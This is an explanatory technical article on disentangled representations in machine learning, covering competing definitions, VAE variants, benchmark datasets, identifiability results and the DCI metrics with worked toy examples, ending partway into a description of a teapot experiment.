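# Disentangled representations: why there is no agreed definition and why the metrics disagree

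## What is a disentangled representation meant to be?

A disentangled representation encodes data so that separate properties occupy separate parts of the code. For example, a machine-learning model receives a picture of a red ball in a room with a blue wall as thousands of pixel values, and almost every property of the scene affects many of those pixels at once. The model might turn the picture into a short list of numbers. This list is disentangled if one number tracks the colour of the ball, another its size and another the colour of the wall, and entangled if changing any one property shifts all the numbers. Most cases fall somewhere in between. Researchers have no agreed definition that would settle these cases, and the scores they compute often conflict.

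### Factors, encoders and codes

A factor of variation (or factor) is a property of the data that can change from one observation to the next. In *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Bachem (2019) illustrates this with computer-drawn scenes of a single object in a room. Six factors determine each picture: the shape, size and colour of the object, the colours of the floor and the wall, and the angle of the camera. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an observation, such as one of these pictures, into a list of numbers called the code. Each entry in the list is a code dimension. Other names for the code are "embedding", "latent vector" and "representation".

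Behind this vocabulary lies a two-step picture of where data come from, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, set out at the start of their study. Some process first draws a value for every factor, then renders an observation from those values. The rendering step turns a few numbers into many. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, while six are enough to specify one of Bachem's scenes. The encoder has to work in the opposite direction, and it receives only the image. In the notation of Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a process g turns the factors v into an observation x, and an encoder r turns x into a code z. (Letters vary between papers. Locatello and colleagues write z for the factors.)

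Most of this research studies encoders that learn only from unlabelled images. The images don't determine which dimension should hold which factor, or on what scale. A code that lists colour before size, or measures size backwards, therefore counts as no worse than one that matches the factors exactly.

### The shared intuition

Most later papers cite an idea from *Representation Learning*, a survey by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). They proposed that some representations make learning easier than others because they tangle up the factors behind the data less. In their example, a photograph combines light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces. Shadows from one object fall on another and create what looks like an edge where there is none. An algorithm could recognise objects more easily if it received the light and the shapes separately.

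Bengio and colleagues distinguished disentangling from the older aim of invariance. An invariant feature stays the same when things irrelevant to the task change. In face recognition, for example, it might not change with gaze direction. This works if the designer knows the task, but one representation may have to serve many tasks, and another task might depend on gaze direction. They therefore advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

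This goal comes without a test for whether a model has reached it. The survey leaves open how to translate it into a training criterion. A year later, Bengio came closer to a definition in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013). He wrote that a representation disentangles the factors if a simple rule, such as a linear one, can predict them from it, ideally using only a few of its elements. Later authors separated the two requirements in this description, that the factors be easy to read from the representation and that each be encoded in a small part of it.

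The promised benefits follow from this separation. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, imagine a simulator that samples shape, colour and size independently, so it can produce a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. A classifier that relies on the part of the code that holds shape should do equally well on all of them, and knowledge about one factor should carry over to combinations that never occurred in training. Carbonneau and colleagues list other claimed benefits, including better predictions on later tasks, less need for labelled examples, interpretability and fairness. Bachem was thinking of robots and self-driving cars, which must handle new situations.

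### The models and the test images

Most of the studies test variants of one model, the variational autoencoder or VAE. An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, which turns the code back into an image, and training adjusts both so that the reconstruction resembles the original. In a VAE, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each code dimension, and the decoder receives a random draw from the distribution they define. Researchers usually take the means as the code. Training maximises E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)). The first term measures how well the model reconstructs the image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output distribution q is from a fixed reference distribution p in which all dimensions vary independently. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins and colleagues set β higher, which limits the information in the code and encourages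 its dimensions to be independent. They expected this to separate the factors into different dimensions, but it also makes reconstruction worse. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, attributed the worse reconstruction to a part of the penalty that grows with the amount of information the code holds about the image. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds a penalty only on dependence between dimensions. The β-TCVAE uses the same penalty but estimates it differently, and the two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariances between dimensions towards zero. AnnealedVAE gradually raises the limit on how much information the code can hold, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time.

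But independent dimensions are not necessarily disentangled. If two factors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, rotating the plane they span by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that are also independent and normally distributed, but each one mixes both factors. Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations leave the overall distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A model trained only on images cannot distinguish between these versions, so it needs some further assumption about the data. To check the resulting code against the factors, a researcher also needs to know what the factors were.

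At first researchers mostly checked for disentanglement by eye. They varied one code dimension, held the others fixed, decoded the result and checked whether a single property of the picture changed. Kim and Mnih considered this useful for spotting failures but too slow and subjective for comparing algorithms. The alternative is a benchmark that records the value of every factor. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) provides 737,280 images of a white square, ellipse or heart, one for each combination of shape, scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. (Colour is nominally a sixth factor, but its only value is white.) *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), which most papers call Shapes3D, does the same for the room scenes above, with 480,000 images. The other commonly used sets are Cars3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D, which show cars, toys and a robotic arm. The MPI3D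 pictures that Locatello and colleagues used are real images of the arm, although people tend to call all of these benchmarks synthetic.

Because dSprites and Shapes3D contain every combination of factor values exactly once, their factors are statistically independent, so you can't predict an object's size from its shape. Factors in real-world data are rarely independent. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, where kind and colour are different concepts but the kind largely determines the colour. Kim and Mnih concede that their notion of disentanglement, which allows neither correlations among factors nor hierarchies over them, is simplistic and suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. They defend it by arguing that even this easy case remained unsolved.

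### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

When the true factor values are available, separation can be defined more exactly. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, name three properties. A code is modular if each dimension conveys information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor is associated with only one or a few dimensions. It is explicit if a simple rule, such as a linear one, recovers a factor's value from the code. For example, if an encoder stores an object's rotation as a sine in one dimension and a cosine in another, and stores nothing else in either, the code is modular but not fully compact.

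Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, independently arrived at almost the same list, which they called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Their "disentanglement" means only modularity, while elsewhere the word covers the whole ideal. Explicitness is also defined differently, though the difference is smaller. Ridgeway and Mozer require the rule that recovers a factor to be simple, whereas Carbonneau and colleagues mainly require that the factor can be recovered completely from the code, and treat a linear rule as just the simplest and arguably the most desirable case. Later papers still use Ridgeway and Mozer's terms. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) offers a separate score for each property and ranks modularity as the most important and compactness as the least, and *Towards an Improved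 Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) sorts scores by the same three names.

Researchers often use mutual information to measure how much information a code dimension conveys about a factor. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. A factor with four equally likely values carries 2 bits of uncertainty, since two yes-or-no questions always identify the value. If knowing a code dimension answers one of those questions and gives no information about the other, its mutual information with the factor is 1 bit. If it answers both, the mutual information is 2 bits, and if the dimension and the factor are independent, it is 0. The code dimensions of a trained model take continuous values, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information. Locatello and colleagues encode 10,000 images, sort the values of each dimension into 20 bins and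 count how often each bin coincides with each factor value.

Many scores start from a table of such figures, called the relation matrix, with one row for each code dimension and one column for each factor. The entries can be mutual information, but Eastwood and Williams instead train a predictor for each factor and record how heavily it relies on each dimension. In a modular code, each row has at most one entry above zero, and in a compact code, each column does. Real tables contain many small and middling entries, so a score also needs a rule for reducing the table to one number. The method that fills the table is called the estimator, and the rule that reduces it is called the aggregation.

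### Three small codes

A toy example shows what the tables look like and where the intuition fails. The data has two independent factors, v1 and v2, each taking the values 0 to 3 with equal probability. The factor v1 combines two fair coin flips, the bits a and b, as v1 = 2a + b. We can compare three codes for this data.

Code A is (v1, v2), a plain copy of the factors. Code B, "split", is (a, b, v2): it stores the two bits of v1 in separate dimensions. Code C, "merged", is (4v1 + v2, a constant): it packs both factors into one number between 0 and 15 and leaves the other dimension idle. For an observation with v1 = 2 and v2 = 3, code A is (2, 3), code B is (1, 0, 3) and code C is 11 followed by the constant. The relation matrices, in bits of mutual information, are:

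| Code | Dimension | Bits about v1 | Bits about v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | v1 | 2 | 0 |
| A | v2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, "split" | a | 1 | 0 |
| B, "split" | b | 1 | 0 |
| B, "split" | v2 | 0 | 2 |
| C, "merged" | 4v1 + v2 | 2 | 2 |
| C, "merged" | constant | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three codes determines both factors exactly, so a sufficiently flexible predictor would do equally well on all of them. Code A is modular and compact, and nobody would dispute that it is disentangled. Code B is modular but not compact, because v1 takes up two dimensions. Code C is compact but not modular, because one dimension carries both factors.

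Explicitness also separates B and C if the rule has to be linear. In code B, 2a + b gives v1 exactly, and v2 has its own dimension. In code C, the best linear rule accounts for 16/17 of the variance in v1 (about 94 per cent) but only 1/17 of the variance in v2 (about 6 per cent). The relation matrix doesn't show this difference and lists 2 bits for each factor, because mutual information measures how much a dimension reveals, however complicated the rule for reading it.

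The informal descriptions do not settle the comparison either. Kim and Mnih, who credit their wording to the survey by Bengio and colleagues, require a change in one dimension to correspond to a change in one factor. Code B meets this requirement and code C does not. Locatello and colleagues start from the same survey, but describe the intuition as requiring that a change in one factor change one element of the representation. Taken literally, this means code B fails, because two of its dimensions change when v1 goes from 0 to 3, and code C passes, because a change in either factor changes only the same single number.

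## Why is there no single accepted definition?

Codes B and C receive opposite verdicts because "one factor per dimension" and "one dimension per factor" are separate requirements. Researchers also disagree about whether a factor must fit into a single number, whether a linear rule must be able to read it, whether the factors must be statistically independent, and what counts as a factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues wrote in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no formal notion of disentanglement was widely accepted yet. Zhang and Sugiyama still found none in *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023). They also noticed that researchers often publish a new score together with a new training method, usually without proving that the method can optimise the score. This practice has probably increased the number of definitions.

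### Which way does the rule run?

Kim and Mnih start from the code, with one factor for each dimension. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017), which introduced DIP-VAE, starts from the factors. They should occupy disjoint subsets of the dimensions, so that a change in one factor causes a "highly sparse change" in the code. Locatello and colleagues also start from the factors but require a change in one factor to change a single entry of the code. They mention that other authors extend the idea to groups of factors.

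Under Kumar and colleagues' wording, code C fails because v1 and v2 share a dimension, and code B passes because v1 has two dimensions to itself. These results are the opposite of those under Locatello and colleagues' definition, even though both definitions describe how a change in a factor should affect the code. The difference comes from the word "disjoint", since requiring only sparse changes would not exclude code C, where every change in a factor changes just one number.

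The direction doesn't matter if each factor has its own component of the code and that component depends on nothing else. If we treat the pair (a, b) in code B as one component, it depends only on v1, and a change in v1 can affect only that pair, so the rule holds in both directions. But trained encoders don't provide this grouping. Locatello and colleagues gave every encoder ten dimensions, while dSprites has only five factors that vary, so some dimensions must encode no factor, share a factor with other dimensions, or mix several factors.

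Papers even use the same name for requirements that run in opposite directions between code and factors. Ridgeway and Mozer define modularity as each code component depending on at most one factor. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, use the word to mean that a change in one factor leads to a change in a single code component. The difference doesn't matter in their own theory, which pairs every factor with one component from the start.

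### Must a factor fit in one dimension?

Suppose an encoder stores an object's orientation as a number of degrees from 0 to 360. When the object turns two degrees, from 359 to 1, the code drops by 358. If the encoder stores the sine and cosine instead, every two-degree turn moves the code by about 0.035. Any single-number code must either jump somewhere or give two orientations the same value. If the code varies smoothly around the whole circle, the difference between its values for an orientation and the opposite orientation changes sign after half a turn. That difference must therefore pass through zero, where the two opposite orientations share a value.

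Ridgeway and Mozer use the sine and cosine code to argue that compactness should not be part of the definition. They say that encoding orientation as one number destroys the natural similarity between neighbouring orientations, which makes the code less useful. They also expect compactness to make training harder. A network that must find a minimal code has few acceptable solutions and may get stuck in a poor one, whereas redundancy allows many equivalent solutions. They acknowledge that compact codes are easier to interpret.

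Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, defend the stricter view. They call a code strongly disentangled if every factor has one dimension of its own, and weakly disentangled if a factor may use several. Under the weak version, finding the dimensions that hold colour might require checking every subset of them, and a ten-dimensional code has 1,023 non-empty subsets. They add that the common scores rely on the strong version, as does the practice of varying one dimension at a time and looking at the decoded pictures. This is a good reason to be clear about what the scores measure, but a weaker reason to adopt the strong version, since the scores could be wrong about codes like the sine and cosine pair.

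The two groups also disagree about what earlier authors meant. Ridgeway and Mozer list Kim and Mnih among those who require compactness, while Mahon and colleagues list them among those whose wording seems to allow several dimensions per factor. Kim and Mnih's definition leaves this open, but elsewhere in the paper they criticise an earlier score because it would accept a factor spread over a linear combination of dimensions "instead of a single dimension". Ridgeway and Mozer's reading therefore seems closer to what Kim and Mnih meant.

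### Must a linear rule be enough?

Ridgeway and Mozer tried measuring explicitness with both a nonlinear classifier and a linear one, logistic regression, and kept the linear one because it was more robust. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) split explicitness into whether the code contains the information and whether a simple rule can extract it. They leave the second part out of their definition.

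Whether a code counts as disentangled can depend on whether the definition requires a linear rule to recover the factors or allows any function. Suppose the factor v1 takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an encoder stores them as 1, 3, 0 and 2. Only one dimension of the code stores v1, that dimension stores nothing else, and a four-row lookup table recovers v1 without error. But the correlation between v1 and the code is zero, so the best linear rule does no better than always guessing the average.

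Linear decoding does not guarantee separation either. Each dimension of the code (v1 + v2, v1 − v2) mixes both factors, but a linear decoder can still recover them perfectly, since v1 is half the sum of the two dimensions and v2 is half their difference. Mahon and colleagues object to Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness measure for this reason. They want each factor to be recoverable along one of the code's axes, while a linear classifier given the whole code can recover it along any direction.

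### Must the factors be independent?

Kim and Mnih assume that the factors are independent, and infer that the dimensions of a good code should be too. They measure departures from independence with the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)), where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set and ∏ q(zⱼ) is what that distribution would be if the dimensions were independent. The total correlation is zero exactly when the dimensions are independent. Kumar and colleagues also want q(z) to split into one distribution per dimension. Some authors treat independence as the definition of disentanglement. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) describes the aim of "fully disentangled" VAEs as finding "statistically independent (disentangled)" components.

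But a code can have independent dimensions and still contain no information about the image. In Kim and Mnih's example, an encoder ignores the image and draws every code from the same fixed distribution, and the total correlation is zero. They therefore regard low total correlation as necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. DIP-VAE's penalty on covariances doesn't even enforce independence, since zero covariance is a weaker condition, as Mahon and colleagues point out. For example, if X is symmetric around zero, X and X² are uncorrelated, although X determines X².

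Whether a disentangled representation needs independent dimensions depends on the data. Suppose two factors are fair coin flips that agree 90 per cent of the time, so each carries about 0.53 bits of information about the other. If an encoder copies each factor exactly into its own dimension, each dimension also carries about 0.53 bits about the factor it does not copy. By a definition based on mutual information, this perfect copy is not modular. Shu and colleagues raise this objection to Ridgeway and Mozer's formulation and offer a pair of properties that avoids it.

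They call these properties consistency and restrictiveness. Imagine a decoder that draws an object from a code, and an oracle that reads the true factors off the drawing. To check whether dimension z1 is consistent with size, we draw a value for z1, then draw the other dimensions twice from their distribution given that value, and decode both codes. Consistency requires the two objects always to have the same size. In symbols, with g for the decoder and e* for the oracle's reading of size, it requires

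E‖e*(g(z1, z_rest)) − e*(g(z1, z′_rest))‖² = 0.

To check restrictiveness, we hold the other dimensions fixed and draw z1 twice. Every factor except size must stay the same. A dimension disentangles size if it passes both tests. Each test draws new values conditionally on the ones it keeps, so it works even when size and colour tend to vary together. Shu and colleagues also give versions for encoders, in which a true generator makes the images and the learned encoder encodes them.

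A latent variable can have one of these properties without the other. If a decoder sets size = z1 and colour = z1 + z2, then fixing z1 fixes the size, but changing z1 also changes the colour, so z1 is consistent with size but not restricted to it. If the decoder instead sets size = z1 + z2 and colour = z2, then z1 affects only size, but fixing z1 doesn't fix the size, so z1 is restricted to size but not consistent with it. Consistency for every factor implies restrictiveness for every factor, and vice versa, so the difference disappears only when the whole code is disentangled.

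In practice, consistency and restrictiveness usually occur together. Shu and colleagues measured both on 864 models of Shapes3D, each trained to achieve one property for one factor, and found a strong correlation that their theory does not predict. They attributed it to the models' inductive biases but could not explain it. They suspect that it misled earlier researchers, who gave a model labels for one factor and concluded that the labels had disentangled it, although such labels guarantee only consistency. However, among the models that Locatello and colleagues had released, they also found one that was consistent but not restrictive for object colour and another with the opposite pattern.

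### Which requirements are essential?

Zhang and Sugiyama tried to bring order to these demands with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them. Their central object is the map m that takes the factors to the code, by first rendering the observation and then encoding it. For two factors, the encoder is modular if m(y1, y2) = (m1(y1), m2(y2)), so that each component of the code is a function of its own factor. It is explicit if some rule h recovers the factors, so that h(m(y)) = y for every combination y. The rule can be as complicated as it likes. They then look for codes that meet part of the list and are still bad:

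- A constant code is perfectly modular, because no component depends on the wrong factor. It is also useless.
- A rotated code is explicit, because we can rotate it back. Its components mix the factors.
- A duplicated code stores all the factors in every component, as in ((y1, y2), (y1, y2)). A decoder can read y1 from the first component alone and y2 from the second alone, so each factor has a component that suffices for it, but the code is not modular.

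The last case, reading each factor from a single component, is one way to define compactness precisely, but it does not ensure separation. Zhang and Sugiyama also prove that an encoder which is both modular and explicit always has a decoder that reads each factor from its own component. Like Ridgeway and Mozer, they conclude that modularity and explicitness should define disentanglement. They object that compactness groups a fault, a component that reveals another component's factor, with something more or less harmless, a component that consists of several numbers, like the sine and cosine pair.

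The code ((y1, y1), y2) meets both requirements even though it stores y1 twice. Changing only one copy produces a code that doesn't correspond to any value of y1. Anyone who wants to explore a model by moving through its code space therefore needs a further condition, that every point in the space represents some combination of factors.

Zhang and Sugiyama show that several definitions share the same structure, including the symmetry-based one that Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2018. Their work is the most careful attempt to narrow the disagreement, and it gives a reasonable answer on direction, compactness and linear decoding. But someone must first supply the list of factors, and the work assumes that we know which numbers in the code form each component.

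### What counts as a factor?

Zhang and Sugiyama use the plane to show that a decomposition into components may not be unique. Horizontal and vertical moves generate the plane, and so do horizontal and diagonal ones. In both cases, we can make the two moves in either order. For example, we can reach an object at (5, 3) by moving 5 horizontally and 3 vertically, or by combining a diagonal move of (3, 3) with a horizontal move of 2. A code that stores the object's position as (5, 3) is disentangled for the usual factors, the horizontal and vertical coordinates, while a code that stores it as (2, 3) is disentangled for the horizontal and diagonal factors.

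On a synthetic benchmark, the programmer who wrote the rendering software has already chosen the true factors. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, doubt that most real data sets have a well-defined set of them. Even where true factors exist, there may be far more of them than the code has dimensions, so the model has to learn an abstraction of the process that generated the data. A finite data set may also not contain enough information to recover them. Independent dimensions would then be a poor description of the data, and insisting on them could be harmful.

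*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* proposes a broader notion called decomposition, which has two requirements. First, the codes of different observations must overlap to an appropriate degree. With too little overlap, the code becomes a lookup table in which similar images can receive unrelated codes, and with too much, it is hard to tell which image produced a given code. Second, the distribution of codes over the whole data set must match a structure that the researcher chooses in advance and builds into the prior, the reference distribution p in the VAE objective. Choosing independent dimensions gives ordinary disentanglement, but the researcher can also choose other structures, such as clusters, hierarchies or sparsity. For instance, a cross-shaped prior in two dimensions favors codes in which usually only one of the two numbers is far from zero.

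Mathieu and colleagues accept that this makes the goal subjective, but reply that disentanglement was always a subjective choice too. That seems to describe practice accurately. However, it also means that two researchers who choose different priors can no longer compare how disentangled their codes are.

### Why unlabelled data cannot decide

A theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that, in general, a model cannot identify the right factors from images alone, however many it is trained on. Let z = (z1, …, zd) be two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere, so every new coordinate depends on every old one.

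The rotation by 45 degrees is the simplest case. Let z1 be the size of an object and z2 its brightness, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and let them be independent and normally distributed. The rotated coordinates are

w1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and w2 = (z2 − z1)/√2.

Both new coordinates have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var z2 − Var z1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. So (w1, w2) has the same distribution as (z1, z2). But if the object grows by one standard deviation and its brightness stays the same, both coordinates of w change, from (0, 0) to (0.71, −0.71).

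One program could render images of an object by sampling its size and brightness. Another could sample w1 and w2, convert them back into size and brightness, and render the object in the same way. The two programs would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so it would be impossible to tell which one made a set of images, however large the set. An encoder that recovers size and brightness would be perfectly disentangled with respect to the first program and completely entangled with respect to the second.

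The theorem does not require normally distributed factors, although the normal distribution's round shape makes this example easy. If the factors are uniformly distributed, we can stretch each one separately until it is normal, rotate them, and then undo the stretching. The theorem does not cover discrete factors, which have no density, but the toy data has the same problem. Its 16 combinations of v1 and v2 are equally likely, so any reshuffling of them leaves the distribution unchanged. Of the roughly 21 trillion reshufflings, only 1,152 keep the two factors separate (24 × 24 ways to relabel the factors' values, times two for swapping the factors).

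According to the theorem, no method can recover the factors from unlabelled observations for every process that could have generated them. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result in 1999. They consider their explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other to be new. Their proof covers only independent factors, although they expect it to extend to dependent ones.

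An unsupervised method may still succeed on a particular data set if its model has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that leads it to represent size and brightness rather than mixtures of the two. The preference has to suit the data, because the same model would fail on images whose real factors were the mixtures. The usual training objective may supply less of this preference than its users assumed. Mathieu and colleagues showed that the β-VAE objective does not change when we rotate the code, provided the prior is a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, as it usually is. When they changed the prior so that directions were no longer interchangeable, disentanglement improved with little or no loss in reconstruction quality.

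### What extra information can restore

Statisticians had already met this problem in independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate signals from recordings that mix them. They call a model identifiable up to a class of changes if any two versions of it that produce the same distribution of observations have codes that differ only by a change in that class. The impossibility theorem shows that independent factors behind an arbitrary rendering process are not identifiable up to any class small enough to keep the factors separate. Locatello and colleagues note that researchers in independent component analysis responded by using data with more structure, such as observations ordered in time or collected in groups.

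The rotated example shows why such structure helps. Suppose the images come from two periods, and size and brightness are independent in both. In the first period, both have variance 1. In the second, the variance of size rises to 4 and that of brightness stays at 1. The rotated coordinates are independent in the first period, but in the second their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, which gives a correlation of −0.6. Requiring independence within each period therefore rules out the rotation. The period is an auxiliary variable, something we observe alongside each image that shifts the distributions of the factors. A class label can also be an auxiliary variable. Two periods are enough to exclude linear mixtures like this one, but excluding nonlinear ones takes more variation and further assumptions.

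Another route is to train on paired samples. If two images differ only in size, the code (z1, z2) changes in one coordinate and (w1, w2) changes in both. Shu and colleagues prove that, if the model reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly, training on pairs that share a known factor guarantees consistency for that factor, and training on pairs that differ only in that factor guarantees restrictiveness. These guarantees can be combined. If one set of pairs guarantees consistency for size and colour together, and another for colour and shape together, using both sets guarantees it for colour alone. Suitable pairs for every factor are enough to disentangle all of them. Models they trained on such complete sets scored consistently high across several data sets.

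These guarantees hold, but finding the factors still depends on human choices. Shu and colleagues suggest collecting pictures of different people who wear the same glasses, which is easier than labelling styles of glasses. Style of glasses then becomes a factor because someone decided to match the pictures that way. With periods, the choice is to assume that the quantities of interest are those that stay independent within each period.

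Identifiability results also guarantee different things, depending on the class of changes they allow. The table shows the three common classes, where z is the vector of true factors, ẑ is the learned code and π is a reordering of the factors. The last three columns show which codes for size z1 and brightness z2 are allowed under each class.

| Class | Allowed change | (2z2, −z1) | (z1³, z2) | 45-degree rotation |
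|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | ẑᵢ = aᵢ·z_π(i) + bᵢ, with aᵢ ≠ 0 | yes | no | no |
| Elementwise nonlinear | ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)), with each hᵢ invertible | yes | yes | no |
| Affine | ẑ = Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | yes | no | yes |

Each class amounts to a definition of disentanglement, because it specifies which differences from the true factors don't matter. The strictest class allows only permutation and rescaling. A code that meets it is modular and compact, and a linear rule recovers every factor. The elementwise class keeps the factors in separate dimensions but doesn't guarantee linear decoding. For example, if z1 is normally distributed and the code stores its cube, the best linear rule accounts for only 60 per cent of the variance in z1. The affine class guarantees linear decoding but not separation, so it allows the 45-degree rotation that the impossibility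 theorem uses as an example of complete entanglement. Whether that rotated code counts as "recovering the factors" therefore depends on which class a theorem uses.

All three classes also assume as many code dimensions as factors. They therefore exclude code B and an orientation stored as a sine and a cosine, both of which Ridgeway and Mozer would accept. Shu and colleagues' definition is more flexible because it can apply to groups, within which the factors may mix freely. A group of dimensions disentangles a group of factors if one invertible function connects the two groups and another connects the remaining dimensions to the remaining factors.

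### The word in research on language models

Recent work on language models uses "disentangled" in another way. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether a model can forget one subject more cleanly if it represents that subject separately from others. They trained six language models on English Wikipedia with a procedure meant to separate biology from the rest, applying it for a different share of the training steps in each model. They then took 1,024 passages from each domain, averaged the model's final-layer activations over each passage and scaled every average to length one. They used three standard statistics to measure how far apart the two resulting clouds of points were, and called a model more "disentangled" if its clouds were farther apart.

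The more disentangled models did lose less of their other knowledge when made to forget biology, roughly four times less with two of the three forgetting methods and 1.3 times less with the third. But this kind of disentanglement doesn't involve listing factors or assigning them to dimensions. Rotating the whole space, even in a way that mixes every dimension with every other, doesn't change the distances between points, so the clouds stay as far apart as before. Under Kim and Mnih's definition, the same rotation could turn a disentangled code into an entangled one.

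## What do Eastwood and Williams require?

Eastwood and Williams measure how far a learned code falls short of a perfect one. They argue that on synthetic data the factors are the perfect code, because the data set's designers intended them to be. A learned code should therefore equal the list of factors, except that it may reorder them and multiply each by a constant. If the code has more dimensions than there are factors, the spare ones should be "dead", carrying no information about any factor. For an object with size s and brightness b, the four-dimensional code (−2b, 0, 3s, 0) is perfect.

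Independent component analysis already had a similar ideal. In 1997 Yang and Amari proposed an error measure that adds a penalty for the rows and a penalty for the columns of the matrix linking true signals to recovered ones. Eastwood and Williams report the two parts as separate scores and allow for spare dimensions.

### From a code to three scores

The procedure needs a trained encoder and a data set with known factors. For each factor, Eastwood and Williams train a regressor to predict that factor from the whole code. They record how much the regressor relies on each code dimension in the relation matrix R, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j.

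They used two kinds of regressor, lasso and random forests. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful dimensions to zero. The importance of a dimension is the absolute value of its weight, once every variable has been scaled to mean zero and variance one. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether dimension 3 is above 0.4. Here, the importance of a dimension is the share of these tests that use it.

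With L code dimensions and K factors, the score for dimension i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ.

The division turns row i into a distribution over the factors, and the sum is minus the entropy of that distribution. Logarithms to base K make the largest possible entropy 1. A dimension that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a dimension that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall disentanglement score, DCI-D, is a weighted average:

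DCI-D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, where ρᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ.

The weight ρᵢ is the dimension's share of all the importance in the matrix, so dead dimensions hardly count.

The completeness score, DCI-C, applies the same idea to the columns. Each column becomes a distribution over the code dimensions, and the logarithm now has base L:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ P̃ᵢⱼ log_L P̃ᵢⱼ, where P̃ᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rₖⱼ, and DCI-C = (1/K) Σⱼ Cⱼ.

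This is a plain average over factors. *LatentVerse* (2026) instead weights each factor by its total importance and calls this the standard method. The two averages agree if every column of R has the same total, which mutual information and lasso weights do not guarantee.

The third score, informativeness, is the regressor's prediction error. Eastwood and Williams divide the root-mean-square error by the factor's standard deviation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Lower is better here, unlike for the other two scores.

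We can apply these formulas to the toy codes by using their mutual information tables as R, a variant that Locatello and colleagues also computed for trained models. In code B, which splits v1 into the bits a and b, every row has one nonzero entry, so every dimension and the whole code score 1 on DCI-D. For DCI-C, the column for v1 is (1, 1, 0), which normalizes to (½, ½, 0). Its entropy to base 3 is log₃ 2, or about 0.63, so v1 scores 0.37. Only one dimension encodes the other factor, which therefore scores 1, so the mean is about 0.68.

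In code C, the merged dimension carries 2 bits of information about each factor. Its row becomes (½, ½), which has a base-2 entropy of 1, so the dimension scores 0. The constant dimension has no importance and therefore no weight, so DCI-D is 0. Each factor uses a single dimension, so DCI-C is 1.

| Code | DCI-D | DCI-C | Error, linear rule | Error, any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
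| B, "split" | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| C, "merged" | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The linear error for code C averages two very different figures, 0.24 for v1 and 0.97 for v2.

Reporting two scores avoids choosing between "one factor per dimension" and "one dimension per factor". But DCI-C also depends on the length of the code. If we add seven dead dimensions to code B, v1 still occupies two dimensions, but the base of the logarithm rises from 3 to 10, which raises DCI-C from 0.68 to 0.85. Comparing DCI-C between models is therefore safest when their codes are equally long.

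DCI-D also has to be read alongside informativeness. A code that keeps v1 and discards v2 has a DCI-D of 1, because no dimension mixes factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) obtained a perfect DCI-D from codes that had lost nine of ten factors.

### The teapot experiment

Eastwood and Williams tested the scores on 200,000 computer-drawn images of a teapot. Five independent, uniformly distributed factors determined each image: the teapot's azimuth (its rotation through a full circle), its elevation (from 0 to 90 degrees), and the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. Shape and lighting stayed fixed.

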